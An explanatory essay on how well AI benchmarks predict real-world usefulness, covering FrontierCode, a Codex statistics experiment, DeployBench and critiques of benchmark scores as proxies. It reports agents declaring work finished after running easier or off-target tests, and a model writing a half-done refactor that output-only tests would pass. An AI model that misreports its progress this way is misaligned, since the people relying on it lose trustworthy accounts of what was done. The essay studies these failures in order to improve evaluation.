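One task asks the model to write a single function for printing warnings and to use it throughout a program. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same for now, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had classed this flaw as a blocker, but a test that compared only the printed output would pass the code.

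Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means doing what a careful developer would do without being told. If a request mentions a bug in one part of the program, a thorough model also fixes the same bug in a neighboring part. Many failures of this kind are errors of omission, like leaving an exclusion out of a claim letter.

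| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

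The models ranked in mostly the same order on both versions (the two rankings correlate at 0.83), although SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. But the gaps between them changed. Claude Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points on the older version and by 19 on the newer one. A company that used the older scores would have picked the same best model but seriously misjudged how much worse a cheaper one would be on bigger, vaguer tasks. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% on the newer version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

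The share of patches that a maintainer would accept is at least as high as these percentages, because patches without blockers can still lose credit. FrontierCode is also still a test with written criteria, so to show how well it predicts acceptance, someone would have to give the same patches to maintainers who hadn't seen the criteria, as METR did with SWE-bench.

Maintainers can also accept flawed changes. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because Cognition's reviews found overlooked flaws in the originals, including a security hole. A deployer that uses its staff's approval as the standard should therefore check some of the approved work.

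### What a right-or-wrong score hides

Some experiments show how much a simple score can miss, though they don't test a model in real work. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 a task from a 2016 statistics competition. Entrants had to write one program to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 datasets they couldn't see. The researchers asked Codex for 20 programs, using the same instructions each time, and compared them with the entries from teams of statisticians.

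The researchers knew the true effects, so they could measure how far off each program was. To put the datasets on a common scale, they divided each error by the standard deviation of the outcome, then took the root mean square over all 7,700 datasets. On this scale, a treatment effect of 0.8 would usually count as large.

| Result | Programs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Didn't run | 3 |
| Typical error over 100 billion standard deviations | 2 |
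| Typical error between 1,000 and 3,000 | 2 |
| Typical error of about 3 | 1 |
| Smaller typical error | 12 |

Eight of the programs did about as well as the middling human entries, and none matched the best. A check only for whether each program ran would have passed 17 of the 20, including the two with the enormous errors. The average error would also mislead, because those two programs alone bring it to about 19 billion. The severity levels in the insurer's inventory avoid both problems.

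The variation between runs is also a warning, because a single try would most likely have produced a usable program even though a second could have produced a disastrous one.

The mistakes were already in the programs, so this is evidence about scoring more than about use. It comes from one task and one model, which newer models have since replaced. With 20 programs, the 95% interval for the share with enormous errors runs from 3% to 30%. In a workplace, anyone who looked at the output would reject an effect of 100 billion standard deviations. The program with a typical error of 3 would probably do more damage, because some of its results might look believable.

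In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined a similar gap between a program that runs and one that does its job. They asked five models to get each of 51 published research projects working on a new computer. A hidden checker then inspected the result in two stages. The first looked for faults that any project could have, such as crashes or missing software. The second, specific to each project, ran a short version of an experiment from the paper and checked that it produced the right kind of output.

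The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 51.0% of the projects and the weakest, GPT-5.4-Mini, on 7.8%. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent had stopped because it considered the work finished. It had usually run a test, but the test was easier than the task or checked something else. For one project, a method of training language models, an easy check would be to see whether the software loads. The hidden checker trained a model for three steps and looked for a file that only the new method writes.

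An agent's report that it has finished a task is therefore weak evidence that it has. General checks on a claim letter would confirm that it is complete, includes the customer's name and has no broken links, but a letter that omits the exclusion would pass them all. The insurer needs checks based on its own inventory of failures, and it can write them only after reviewers have found what goes wrong.

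### Whether benchmark success is a weak proxy

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that success on benchmarks is often a weak proxy for what people want from a system. It bases this on 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law, and describes three recurring faults: an easily measured quantity replaces the thing that matters, a short-term result is treated as a lasting one, or an average hides failures among particular groups.

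These are useful questions to ask of any score, but the 28 cases can't show how often benchmarks mislead, because something went wrong in all of them. A fair test would also count the systems that scored well and then worked well. Several of the cases also involve systems that aren't generative AI, such as COMPAS, which US courts use to predict reoffending, and a hospital warning system that missed 67% of sepsis cases. The benchmarks for such systems have little in common with those for language models.

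Calling a test score a "weak proxy" also combines several claims, and the experimental results differ for each. A score can be badly wrong as a forecast of how often a model will succeed at work, as the Oxford and METR results show. It can be more reliable for ranking models, since the order on FrontierCode mostly held when the tasks became harder. It was a poor guide to the kinds of error in METR's review, where three models with similar scores had different faults.

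Mondal and Bhardwaj define usefulness as the change in what a person can do because of the system. To measure that, a deployer has to compare people who have the system with people who don't, because an error rate isn't enough. In the studies here, test scores didn't even predict whether the system would help. The models in the Oxford and physician studies had done well on medical tests, but only the physician study found a benefit. An earlier METR experiment found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

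The usual response is to build benchmarks from real work, as NOHARM and FrontierCode do. They expose faults that exam questions and simple tests miss, such as omitted medical tests or a bug fixed in only one of two places. This approach addresses much of the mismatch between test and job, and some of the problems with scoring. But NOHARM's cases couldn't show that physicians would ignore good advice until Wu and colleagues included physicians in the experiment. Similarly, a test on the insurer's old claims will probably reveal most of the assistant's errors, but very little about what handlers will do with its drafts.

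### When use goes better than the test

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. Some accept incomplete solutions, while others reject correct ones, for instance because the tests require details that the instructions never mentioned. A solution rejected for that reason may still be what a user would want.

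The rest of the application can also improve on the model. In the physician study's benchmark, tools that search medical sources before they answer had the lowest rates of severe error. A hospital that tested only a general model might reject an application that would have worked well. People also catch mistakes, as the clinicians at Stanford did when they discarded many of the worst drafts of patient messages.

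A model with a poor result may still be better than the alternative. In NOHARM, individual models made recommendations with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing had that potential in 37%. Comparing a model with doing nothing is useful where people would otherwise get no advice, but a deployer whose staff already do the work should compare the model with them, as in silent running.
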